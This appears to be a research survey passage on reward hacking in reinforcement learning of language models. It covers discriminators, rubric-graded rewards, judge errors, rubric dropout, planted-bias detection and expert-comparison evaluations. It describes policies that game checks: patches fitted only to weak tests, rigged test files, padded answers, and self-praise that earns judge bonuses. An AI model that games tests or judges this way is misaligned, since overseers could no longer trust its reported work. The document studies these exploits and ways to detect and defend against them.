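A discriminator trained on demonstrations can reduce the reward for hacking, as Damani and colleagues found with VARL on Countdown-Code. VARL multiplies the verifier's reward by the discriminator's score, so honest attempts get a higher average reward than a hack that always passes only if their pass rate exceeds the ratio of the hack's discriminator score to theirs. The discriminator therefore has to score hacks well below honest attempts, which it can do only if the two differ in the features it compares. They differ on Countdown-Code because the feature map keeps the test file, which most demonstrations leave unchanged, so any change to it is easy to detect.

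Suppose a real project has weak tests. A small, tidy patch that handles only the inputs in the tests always passes, while a proper repair passes 20% of the time. If both look like ordinary small edits and the discriminator gives each 0.5, the average reward is 0.5 for the shortcut patch and 0.1 for the proper repair. Under plain RLVR, the averages would be 1 and 0.2. The ratio is five to one either way, so the demonstrations do nothing to discourage the shortcut.

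This case is constructed, but experiments support parts of it. In the bug-fixing runs, training on the discriminator alone did not improve accuracy, so the discriminator evidently couldn't distinguish working patches from broken ones. Rajan also cites a study in which a language model judge identified malicious patches on SWE-bench Verified with just 55.4% accuracy. A discriminator should do much better against the degenerate answers that fool language model judges, because no expert writes anything like them, but Damani and colleagues did not test this.

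The choice of features can introduce the same problem. If the Countdown-Code discriminator read only the solution file, a wrong expression paired with a rigged test would look much like an honest solution, and the hack would again be the better choice.

### Most of the demonstrations must be clean

A discriminator rewards whatever the demonstrations contain, including hacks. Let $c$ be the share of hacks among the demonstrations for some type of problem, and suppose the policy has already reached the point where it always hacks. All its passing outputs are then hacks, and the best discriminator gives a hack $c/(1+c)$. It gives an honest solution 1, because only demonstrations contain honest solutions. If honest attempts pass with probability $p$ and hacks always pass, hacking earns more on average when:

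$$\frac{c}{1+c} > p, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad c > \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If the policy can solve 20% of the problems honestly, hacking is the better strategy only when more than 25% of the demonstrations are hacks. If it can solve 5%, that threshold drops to about 5.3%. On puzzles that the policy solves 1% of the time, the threshold is about 1%, which is lower than the share of hacks in the o4-mini data. A dataset can therefore have few enough hacks to discourage hacking on average but still fail to discourage it on the hardest problems, especially if the expert also cheated mostly on those.

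This calculation assumes an ideal discriminator that sees no other difference between the policy and the expert. It is not a reliable forecast of how much hacking will occur, since VARL's policy hacked less than such calculations predict. Khalifa and colleagues measured the danger of contaminated demonstrations directly for SFT followed by RLVR, so the evidence for it doesn't depend on the formula.

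Cleaning the demonstrations requires a better check than the one used in training. Countdown-Code has an exact check that only has to run once over the data, but for human work a better check may not exist. The fixes in the bug-fixing data come from programmers who wanted their submissions accepted. If any of them tailored their code to the tests, the discriminator would learn to classify such code as expert work.

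### The discriminator must keep training

At the start of training, the discriminator has been trained only on the hacks that the early policy writes. Suppose we train it until it separates those outputs from the demonstrations and then freeze it. Later the policy finds a new kind of hack, which the discriminator scores at 0.7. The hack always passes, so it earns 0.7 each time. Honest work that passes 20% of the time with a score of 0.5 earns only 0.1 on average, so the policy shifts to the hack, and the frozen discriminator never lowers the hack's score. If the discriminator keeps training instead, that score falls toward zero, because the hack becomes common among policy outputs and stays absent from the demonstrations.

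Damani and colleagues don't report a run with a frozen discriminator, so the need for retraining is an inference. It fits the brief rise in hacking early in their Countdown-Code run, and Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in a related setting that also supports it. Fine-tuning a language model judge on tokens known to fool it reduced the average number of false positives per GRPO run from 655 to 42, and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred across two datasets. But a new search against the fine-tuned judges still found tokens with false positive rates of 8.75% to 31%, so fixing the known flaws once left others to exploit.

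VARL's update schedule may let a new hack become common before discriminator training resumes. VARL skips a discriminator update whenever accuracy on the latest batch is at least 80%, and half of each batch is demonstrations. In the worst case, the discriminator mistakes only the new hack for expert work and classifies everything else correctly. Its accuracy then stays at 80% or more until the hack exceeds 40% of the policy's half of the batch.

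A policy can learn to exploit the discriminator as well as the verifier, even if the discriminator keeps training, because the discriminator is a learned model with its own weaknesses. The swings in story length under VARL's raw-story discriminator are a measured example, and they were easy to notice. A policy that fooled the verifier and the discriminator with the same output would score high on both, and only a check kept out of training could reveal that the work was bad.

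## Rubrics graded by language models, and how training exploits them

A *rubric* is a list of what a good answer to a single prompt should contain. Someone has to write this list, whereas a discriminator learns what expert work looks like without a description. A language model called the *judge* marks each item as met or not met, which makes it possible to run reinforcement learning on a question like a worried parent's, which has no answer key or unit tests. But the judge makes mistakes and the list leaves things out, and a policy can exploit both.

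### From expert knowledge to a reward

Experts can write the criteria. Physicians wrote them for HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations. Licensed clinicians wrote them for DistressBench, a set of 718 conversations that Scale Labs released in October 2026 to test how models respond to people in distress. Training often uses many more prompts than experts can write criteria for, so developers also have a language model derive the criteria from a reference answer, much as RLVRR does with its keywords.

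RubricHub, a dataset of this second kind, supplied the training rubrics for two of the studies below. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) prints one of its medical rubrics in full. It has 16 criteria for grading answers to a question about the age at which children typically get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Some criteria cover facts a doctor would care about, such as that the injury is most common between ages 2 and 3. Others require the exact phrase "ligament laxity", a section titled "Upper Age Limit", and at least two uses each of two synonyms for the injury, while another requires the answer to be brief.

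To turn the marks into a reward, let $g_k$ be 1 if the judge marks criterion $k$ as met and 0 otherwise. A criterion has a positive weight $w_k$ if it describes something desirable and a negative one if it describes a fault. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the reward as:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{k:\,w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

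An answer earns the weight of each positive criterion it meets and each negative criterion whose fault it avoids, so the reward runs from 0 to 1. The next table applies this to four criteria adapted from the elbow rubric, with invented weights and the last criterion reworded as a fault.

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Padded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says the injury is most common between ages 1 and 4 | 5 | met | met |
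| Names it as radial head subluxation or an equivalent | 3 | met | met |
| Contains the exact phrase "ligament laxity" | 2 | not met | met |
| Includes unrelated details of treatment or diagnosis | −2 | not met | met |

The short answer gets (5 + 3 + 0 + 2)/12 ≈ 0.83, and the padded one gets (5 + 3 + 2 + 0)/12 ≈ 0.83, because it gains 2 points for the extra phrase and loses 2 for the digression. If the judge overlooks the digression, the padded answer gets a perfect 1 and GRPO reinforces it.

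Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, proposed using such checklists as the main reward in GRPO, as a middle ground between a pass-or-fail check and people's overall preferences. On a HealthBench set, their best version scored up to 28% higher (relative) than a simpler method in which the judge gives each answer a single rating. They also report that it matched or surpassed rewards derived from expert-written reference answers. But HealthBench is itself scored with rubrics, so a policy that has learned to satisfy checklists has an advantage on it.

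### Credit that better judges refuse

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI, including Gunjal, set out to measure how much of the improvement under rubric rewards is real. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts. For each domain, they did one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, the open model GPT-OSS-120B, keeping all other settings the same.

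A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers with the same rubrics but had no influence on training. The panel's score is the gold reward, and a criterion counts as met only if all three models agree that it is. The gold reward and the training reward use the same rubrics and formula, so any gap between them comes from the judges.

To track that gap, they look only at criteria the policy has just learned to satisfy, at least in the training judge's view. Let $N_{i,k}$ be 1 if the training judge credits criterion $k$ on prompt $i$ now but did not at the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier. Let $J_{i,k}$ be 1 if all three panel members reject it. The *exploitation rate* is:

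$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,N_{i,k}\,J_{i,k}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,N_{i,k}}$$

If the newly credited criteria have a total weight of 200 and the panel unanimously rejects criteria with a combined weight of 78, the rate is 39%. A criterion that only two of the three panel members reject doesn't count toward the 78.

| Domain | Training judge | Agreement with panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
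|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medical | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, the panel rejected about two thirds of the credit the policy was newly getting. Larger policies gave a similar result. With 14B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5 and the same weak judge, the share of new credit that the panel rejected also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

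The share of false credits can rise because false credits become more common or because real improvements become rarer, and both seem to have happened. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then drifted down to 0.36, while the number of false credits grew. So training against the weak judge did improve the policy before exploitation became dominant.

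Results on HealthBench, graded by GPT-4.1, were similar. Under the weak judge, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. (The paper reports this as a loss of 25% of the gain, but its scores give 19%.) Under the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 and stayed close to that.

The panel can also be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared each model's marks with those of medical and science experts, using macro-F1, which averages a model's performance on passes and on failures. Panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, scored just over 80, so by this test it is as good as the models checking it. Some of the 15% to 28% in the strong runs may therefore be the panel's mistakes. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 on medicine and 74.5 on science, only about four to six points lower. No policy had optimized these answers against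 it, and the gap became large once training began.

### How a judge misreads a criterion

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge marked a criterion as met and the panel unanimously marked it as unmet. GPT-5.4 described what went wrong in each case, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into categories. Nearly all fell into three, illustrated here with made-up answers to the elbow question.

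- *Partial compound* (36.0%): the criterion has several parts and the answer satisfies only some. The rubric asks for the lower and upper limits of the age range, and the answer gives only the upper one.
- *Implicit as explicit* (34.6%): the judge fills in something the answer never says. The rubric asks why the injury becomes rare after age 5. The answer says that it does, and the judge infers the reason.
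- *Imprecise verification* (29.4%): the answer is on the right subject but makes a different claim. The rubric asks for a peak between ages 2 and 3, and the answer says "toddlers".

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each error type were nearly the same for both judges, in both domains and throughout training. As it trained, the policy got more credit from the same exploits.

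The largest subtype of error, at 32.9%, is giving credit when the answer has only one of the two things a criterion requires. The grading prompt already included an instruction to mark a criterion as met only if every part was met, so stricter instructions may not help much. A rubric writer could instead split each compound criterion in two, but this would not fix the other two kinds of error, which depend on how literally the judge reads the answer.

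### A signal for when to stop

Running three frontier models on every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a signal that uses only the policy's own probabilities, with no judge. It relies on the policy doing much better when the rubric is in its prompt. On medical questions, the untrained 7B model scored 0.75 with the panel when given the criteria, while no checkpoint of the weak-judge run scored above 0.38 without them.

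Let $C$ be the rubric for prompt $x$. At each checkpoint, they give the policy the rubric, sample ten answers to each of 300 prompts, and compute how probable the same policy finds those answers with and without the rubric. The difference, averaged per token, is the *self-internalization gap*:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,C)}\left[\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,C)}{|y|}\right]$$

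Here $|y|$ is the length of the answer in tokens. If the average log-probability per token is −0.5 with the rubric and −0.8 without it, the gap is −0.3. The gap moves toward zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would have written with it. When the gap stops moving or reverses, the policy has stopped learning to satisfy the rubric, regardless of the training judge's score.

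Within each run, the gap correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of when that score did. The training judge's score kept rising until the end of the run or very near it, so it could not be used to decide when to stop. Using the gap instead had only a small practical benefit in these runs, however. In the weak medical runs at three model sizes, stopping at the gap's peak lowered the panel's score by at most 0.13% from the best checkpoint, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the training judge's peak.

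The signal also doesn't test whether the rubric is sound. In the strong-judge runs, the gap kept closing until the last checkpoint, which would suggest that training should continue, even though other evidence from the medical run suggests that the answers were getting worse.

### A good judge with an incomplete rubric

For that evidence, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three panel models to compare the final policy's medical answers with those of the starting model, first with the rubric and then without it. With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the starting model on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

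| Quality | Starting model | After training with the strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer had grown from 2,086 characters to 5,778. A better judge helps, since overall quality fell less than half as much under the strong judge as under the weak one in both domains. But the strong judge was applying the rubric more or less correctly, so a more accurate one would have rewarded the same long answers.

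The cause seems to be what rubrics leave out. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 12,956 criteria by what they check and found that 90.2% of the weight rewards the presence of something, such as a fact, a list, a disclaimer or a format. Only 8.6% depends on the absence of errors or unwanted content. It's much easier to list what an answer should mention than all the ways it could be bloated or subtly wrong. After training, the policy satisfied 42.5% of the presence criteria, up from 27.6%, while the figure for absence criteria slipped from 51.6% to 49.6%. The biggest gain was in safety disclaimers, which take no medical knowledge to add and rose from 25.6% to 60.4%.

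Answers that satisfied more presence criteria also contained more false claims, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed. The policy made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims. This evidence is all correlational, since nobody retrained the policy on a better-balanced rubric to see whether the problem went away.

The judges without a rubric were not entirely neutral either. They had instructions to count false claims, score conciseness separately, and rank a short accurate answer above a longer one with several errors. These instructions are sensible, but they amount to a small rubric that penalizes what training had encouraged. On HealthBench's questions, where the trained policy's answers lengthened less, the judges' overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. The HealthBench score rose by almost half during that run, so an improvement on a rubric benchmark doesn't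 guarantee better answers.

One way to repair a rubric is to add penalties for known faults. Yang and colleagues describe an existing method that appends a fixed set of negative criteria to every rubric, though someone has to write them. Penalties can also backfire. In *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, Nagori (2026) trained models to answer questions from retrieved documents, using easily computed measures of word overlap in place of a judge's criteria. A formatting penalty, added to prevent gaming, led the models to copy from the documents almost word for word. The copy rate was 0.99 with the penalty and 0.27 with a cleaning step alone. On a set of biomedical questions, models trained with the standard setup averaged 0.21 in accuracy, down from 0.51 before training, although a judge without reference answers would have rated the copied text as highly faithful to its sources.

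### Hiding part of the rubric at each step

Yang and colleagues, also mostly at Scale AI, leave the rubric as it is and change which parts of it count. At every training step, *Rubric Dropout* removes a random fraction $f$ of a prompt's criteria from the reward, always keeping at least three. With $m_k$ equal to 1 for a criterion that stays and 0 for one that goes, and with only positive weights, the reward becomes:

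$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k g_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

All the answers in a GRPO group share the same selection of criteria, because scores from different halves of the rubric can't be meaningfully compared. The judge still marks every criterion in one call, so the change requires no extra calls.

Randomly dropping criteria doesn't change which answers the reward favors on average, but it makes the reward noisier for answers whose lead depends on a single criterion. Suppose one answer leads its group by 4 points because it meets one criterion of weight 4, and another leads by 4 because it meets four criteria of weight 1. If each criterion independently has a 50% chance of staying, both leads average 2, but the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times 4^2}=2$ for the first and $\sqrt{0.25\times 4\times 1^2}=1$ for the second. A trick that satisfies one heavily weighted criterion therefore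 gets a less reliable reward than an answer that is better in many small ways. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have shown it is the mechanism.

They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and tested the models every 20 steps on questions from other datasets, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold judge. Developers don't train against Sonnet because it costs 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini. The table gives the gold score in percent, averaged over steps 400 to 600.

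| Policy | Domain | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Medical | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B | Science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | Medical | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B | Science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | Medical | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B | Science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. The 8B science policy peaked at 67.5% near step 200 without dropout, and at 69.8% with half the criteria dropped. The dropout run's late average of 57.4% is well below both peaks, so stopping the ordinary run at its peak would produce a better model than continuing to train with dropout. Dropout is most useful when a developer can't tell when to stop.

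The medical gains are also close in size to the variation between runs. Almost every figure comes from a single run. Yang and colleagues ran only one setting twice (the 4B medical policy with half the criteria dropped), and it scored 26.2% and 23.1%. That 3.1-point difference is larger than any medical gain in the table. The science gains at 8B are more convincing because they are about twice that size.

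Dropping 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse results than dropping none, presumably because the remaining criteria no longer covered the subject. A method that does roughly the opposite, giving extra weight to the criteria on which a group's answers differ most, also did worse than ordinary training (27.0% against 28.2% for the 8B medical policy).

Rubrics often contain overlapping criteria, which weakens dropout. If three criteria cover the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, the requirement disappears only one time in eight. *Block Dropout* groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group together, which raises that chance to one in two. Yang and colleagues report that it beat ordinary dropout in all six combinations of domain and model size, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8-point gain comes from the 4B medical setting, where they ran each method twice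 and compared the later runs. In the earlier runs, block dropout scored 1.1 points lower than ordinary dropout.

Neither version adds anything to the rubric. If no criterion penalizes padding, no random selection of criteria will penalize it either.

### Planting a bias to see when the policy finds it

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly when reward hacking begins, which makes it hard to test methods for detecting it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by adding a known flaw to the reward. In its testbed, CHERRL, one judge grades the answer against the rubric, and a second adds a bonus of 0.5 if the answer contains a particular irrelevant feature. If that feature is self-praise, for example, an answer that deserves 0.6 gets 1.1 when it praises itself. CHERRL logs the two scores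 separately, which shows when they diverge.

They trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench and on instruction-following prompts from the VerInstruct dataset. Each run had one of four planted preferences: particular words, a particular layout, phrases of blessing, or self-praise. The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs. They date the *onset* of hacking to the first step at which the two scores have clearly separated and the preferred feature is common among high-scoring answers.

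| Data | Planted preference | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

The odds ratio describes the first 60 steps, before any hacking. It is the odds of finding the feature in a good answer divided by the odds of finding it in a bad one, so a value below 1 means the feature tends to accompany bad answers. Features that accompanied good answers became common early, while self-praise, which mostly didn't, took more than 450 steps. This fits the earlier finding by Egashira and colleagues that a trigger is more likely to fade if the outputs containing it are worse than average. However, the evidence is limited to three runs per dataset.

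How fast a hack spreads after onset seems to depend on how hard it is to produce. The layout preference spread more slowly than the other three. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained model to follow each preference, it succeeded only 66% of the time on layout, compared with at least 95% on each of the others. Changing the size of the bonus hardly affected the speed.

Policies that hacked the reward ended up less capable than the one trained with an unbiased reward. On HealthBench, training with the unbiased reward raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. The policies that exploited words or blessings still scored slightly higher than before training.

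Because the onsets are known, detectors can be graded against them. Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads the training log, which contains the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores but not the separate bonus. The agent compares early and late answers, guesses what the shortcut is, counts how often it occurs, and narrows down the step at which it took hold. Over the six runs, its best version was off by a total of 120 steps, 82 of them from the slow-spreading layout hack. Claude Code, a general coding agent, was off by 198 to 420 steps, depending on the model behind it. Simpler monitors that examine each step's answers in isolation missed three of the six cases, which makes sense because a blessing at the end of a medical answer looks suspicious only once you notice that every answer has one. All six runs contained a hack, so this comparison doesn't show how often the agent would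 raise a false alarm. The agent also doesn't fix the reward, so someone still has to do that.

### Going back to the expert

One fix is to show the expert the policy's current outputs and revise the reward accordingly. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tests this on two tasks, with a Claude model in place of the human expert. Qwen3-8B writes short stories with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert, and Claude Haiku 4.5 plans experiments in AI alignment research with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. The expert scores an output and writes a detailed review of it. Because expert reviews are assumed to be scarce, a judge built from the same model as the policy provides the reward during training.

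In the version with rubrics, the procedure is as follows:

1. The expert model reviews a sample of the policy's outputs.
2. The same model writes several candidate rubrics, each based on ten outputs, its own reviews of them, and the cheap judge's attempts at grading them.
3. The three rubrics that bring the cheap judge closest to the expert's scores become the reward.
4. The policy trains for 50 steps.
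5. The expert scores 100 new outputs. If the average has not fallen significantly, training continues from step 4. Otherwise, the process returns to step 1.

Stopping promptly matters because Ye and Benton found that a policy that has over-optimized is hard to bring back.

Success is measured as a share of the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores, which is treated as the maximum. The number of reviews is also given relative to direct training.

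| Cheap judge | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's grading prompt, no updates | 8% | 39% |
| Rubrics, revised during training | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer reviews | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on expert reviews, less data | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on expert reviews, more data | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

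Rubrics clearly helped the weaker model but not the stronger one, for which the plain grading prompt did slightly better. Even for stories, almost all the benefit came by the end of the first revision. Later rubrics soon gave nearly every story a high score, so GRPO had little to learn from. Fine-tuning the judge on the expert's reviews worked much better.

The expert's written comments mattered more than the scores. A judge fine-tuned to predict only the score broke down within 200 steps of each update, while a judge trained on the comments alone did as well as one trained on both. This is convenient for human experts, who may find it easier to say what is wrong with a story than to rate it out of 100.

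The reviews would still take a lot of work. The smallest fine-tuning setup for stories began with 3,000 reviews and added 1,500 at each update. At 15 minutes per review, the first batch alone would take 750 hours. The 100% mark also means only that Claude Opus rated the policy's outputs as highly as those from direct training. Even direct training had to be stopped early because the policy's outputs eventually became nearly identical to one another.

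### Fitting the rubric to the expert's own work

Meta AI's approach, from September 2026, uses human work instead of reviews. It starts from the observation that language model judges often prefer a model's writing to an expert's. According to *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), the news site Novaknown's account of Meta's research blog, the researchers removed a section from published computer science papers and had Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 write a replacement of about the same length. The same two models then served as judges and preferred the replacement in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. When GPT-5.6 wrote a rubric for each section in the usual way, the replacement scored higher every time. The rubrics tended to reward breadth and smooth prose, and to penalize authors for deliberate omissions.

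The Scale AI study uses judges without a rubric to show that a rubric has failed, but such judges can also favor the model, at least when they aren't instructed to penalize padding.

Meta's RL-XAR (reinforcement learning from expert-aligned rubrics) revises the instructions for writing rubrics until the expert's original outscores the model's version, trains the policy on the resulting rubrics, and then repeats the process with the improved policy. In an early test on 52 examples, with some papers held out for validation, the expert's average lead on the held-out papers rose from −4.2 to +2.76 over seven rounds of revision. The rubric acts as a discriminator, and retraining it against each new policy is the same idea as in VARL. Unlike in VARL, people can read the rubric and notice if it has started to reward something silly, but it may share a discriminator's tendency to rely on surface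 differences.

Meta's researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on 2,243 sections from 561 papers, with a larger Qwen model as the judge. On a scale where the human originals get 10, the trained model scored 9.60 on the least favorable of three learned rubrics. In story writing it rose from 2.8 to 8.2, ahead of the best frontier model in the comparison, which scored 6.8. On Wikipedia articles it rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 7.9. The researchers attribute this partly to the limits of the training judge. GPT-5.6 did the final grading with rubrics from Meta's method, and the researchers acknowledge that these may favor their model.

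Jason Weston, one of the researchers, announced the work by claiming that "we've solved the AI slop problem". As Novaknown points out, the human evidence for this is 38 judgments. In 18 of them, the researchers compared sections written for their own papers and preferred the trained model to the untrained one 16 times. In the other 20, readers compared stories and preferred the trained model 19 times. Those margins are too wide to be luck, so training evidently improved the writing. But in all 38 judgments, people compared the trained model's text only with text from the same model before training, never with the expert's.

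## Measuring the part of quality that no check covers

Meta's 38 judgments showed that training had improved the writing, but not how close the writing came to an expert's. A training reward can't measure this either. Other methods can, though each misses some failures.

### Stand-ins that a program can compute

For bug fixes, Damani and colleagues measured token edit distance, reasoning that human patches usually change little. They aligned the tokens that the buggy program and the patch have in common, then counted the deletions and insertions. Replacing `^` with `**` gives a distance of 2.

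Edit distance is easy to compute and repeatable, and it detects wholesale rewrites, but it doesn't measure whether the right tokens changed. Renaming a variable that appears 20 times gives a distance of 40, even if a reviewer would welcome the change, while introducing a one-line security hole might give 10. Making no edits gives 0 but leaves the bug in place, so edit distance means little without the pass rate.

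The average edit size can also mislead. If half of the human fixes change 5 tokens and half change 45, a model that always changes 25 matches the human average but never makes an edit of either size. Damani and colleagues therefore compare the whole distribution of edit sizes. When edit size is part of the reward, as in the edit-penalty experiments, small edits are no longer independent evidence of better patches.

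### A judge kept out of training

GPT-5.5, the held-out judge for the stories, is a stronger model than the Gemini training judge, comes from another company and uses a different prompt. If the policy has found a phrase that Gemini happens to score highly, GPT-5.5 is less likely to reward it. A large gap between the two judges' scores suggests that the policy has exploited the training judge.

A held-out judge can't reveal a bias it shares with the judge used in training, such as a preference for model-written text. Its verdicts can also be unstable. According to Tu and colleagues, changing the random seed or the order of the options can move scores by as much as the gains that papers report. They recommend scoring the same outputs with several prompt templates and publishing the spread.

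Developers also have to keep the judge out of model selection. Using its scores to choose among 20 checkpoints optimizes against it, though much more weakly than training on those scores would. If developers do this, the final comparison needs new prompts and preferably another judge.

### Winning more often with less variety

A *win rate against expert work* is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's output to the expert's. The experts' own stories have a win rate of 50% by construction, so 50% marks parity with the experts. But the win rate doesn't measure how much worse the model's losing outputs are or whether its outputs resemble one another.

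Suppose ominous stories beat the human story 30% of the time and all other stories beat it 15% of the time. If a model writes ominous stories with probability $s$, its win rate is:

$$0.30\,s + 0.15\,(1-s)$$

The win rate is 16.5% when 10% of the stories are ominous, 22.5% when half are, and 30% when all are. The judge reads one pair at a time, so the hundredth ominous story is as likely to win as the first. Any score that averages over single outputs is highest when every output is of the kind that scores best. This fits the story experiment, where RLVR's stories won most often and were the least varied.

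### Comparing whole distributions

The 15 story features that Damani and colleagues compared have 3 to 10 possible values each, and GPT-5.5 labeled 200 stories from each method. For one feature, let $p_k$ be the share of the model's stories with value $k$ and $q_k$ the share of human stories with that value. *Feature entropy* measures how widely the model's stories spread over the values, and *total variation distance* (TVD) measures how far the model's shares are from the human ones:

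$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k, \qquad \text{TVD}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k-q_k|$$

Entropy is 0 when every story has the same value. TVD ranges from 0 when the shares are identical to 1 when they don't overlap. The paper averages each measure over the 15 features.

Take tone, with 10% of human stories and 50% of the model's stories ominous. If the only labels are "ominous" and "other", then:

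$$\text{TVD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|0.5-0.1| + |0.5-0.9|\big) = 0.4$$

Matching the human shares would require changing the tone of 40% of the model's stories. The model's stories are split evenly between the two labels, which gives them an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two labels. The human stories have an entropy of 0.47 bits, so by this measure the model looks more varied than the humans.

Now suppose there are ten tones, each accounting for 10% of the human stories. The model still writes ominous stories half the time and divides the other half equally among the remaining nine. The human entropy is $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits and the model's is about 2.58, so the model's stories now look less varied than the human ones. TVD is still 0.4. Entropy therefore depends heavily on how finely the labels divide the stories, and high entropy isn't necessarily humanlike.

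Small samples inflate total variation distance. Two samples of 200 stories drawn from the same even distribution over ten tones would differ by about 0.12 on average, by chance alone. An evaluation should therefore also report the distance between two sets of human stories, each the same size as the samples it compares.

Measuring each feature separately also misses combinations. If half of people's stories are ominous horror and half are cheerful comedy, a model that writes half cheerful horror and half ominous comedy has a TVD of 0 for both genre and tone. One story per prompt isn't enough to tell whether the model would write nearly the same story again. The labels also capture little of a story's quality, since a dull story can have the same genre, tone and pacing as a good one.

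### Asking experts without telling them who did the work

The most direct test is to ask people who do a job which of two pieces of work is better, without telling them who produced each one. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI did this for 44 occupations, from nurses to film editors, in *GDPval* (2025). Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable made by a human. In one, a concierge at a private golf club needs an illustrated PDF on handling members' lodging reservations. The average task takes a professional about seven hours.

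The published comparisons use a subset of 220 tasks, five per occupation. Each model attempted every task three times. Three experts in the occupation compared each attempt with the human deliverable and explained their choice. This required 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took over an hour, so the total for one model was about a year of full-time work.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the original study, with 47.6% of its deliverables judged as good as or better than the human one. In Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues' *GDPval* poster (2026), the top model reached roughly 74%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The announcement doesn't specify whether human experts graded the deliverables, so these figures may not be strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

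All these scores count ties as successes, so a model can score above 50% while losing more often than it wins. For example, a model with 40% wins, 15% ties and 45% losses scores 55%. Reporting wins, ties and losses separately would avoid this.

The GPT-5.5 figures seem to be OpenAI's latest comparison of models with human work on these tasks. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gave scores on GDPval-AA v2 instead. According to Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*, GDPval-AA lets models use a command line and a web browser on the public tasks, and computes Elo ratings from blind pairwise comparisons. Claude Fable 5 had 1,760, GPT-5.6 Sol 1,748 and GPT-5.5 1,494. On the usual Elo scale, Sol's 254-point lead over GPT-5.5 means it should win about 81% of their comparisons. OpenAI's table lists no rating for human work, so these numbers don't show how either model compares with a professional.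 The September tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* leave out GDPval altogether.

### What the experts could and couldn't judge

The comparisons in GDPval were not perfectly blind. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files, but OpenAI's models used many em dashes and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. An expert who recognizes a model may judge its work differently.

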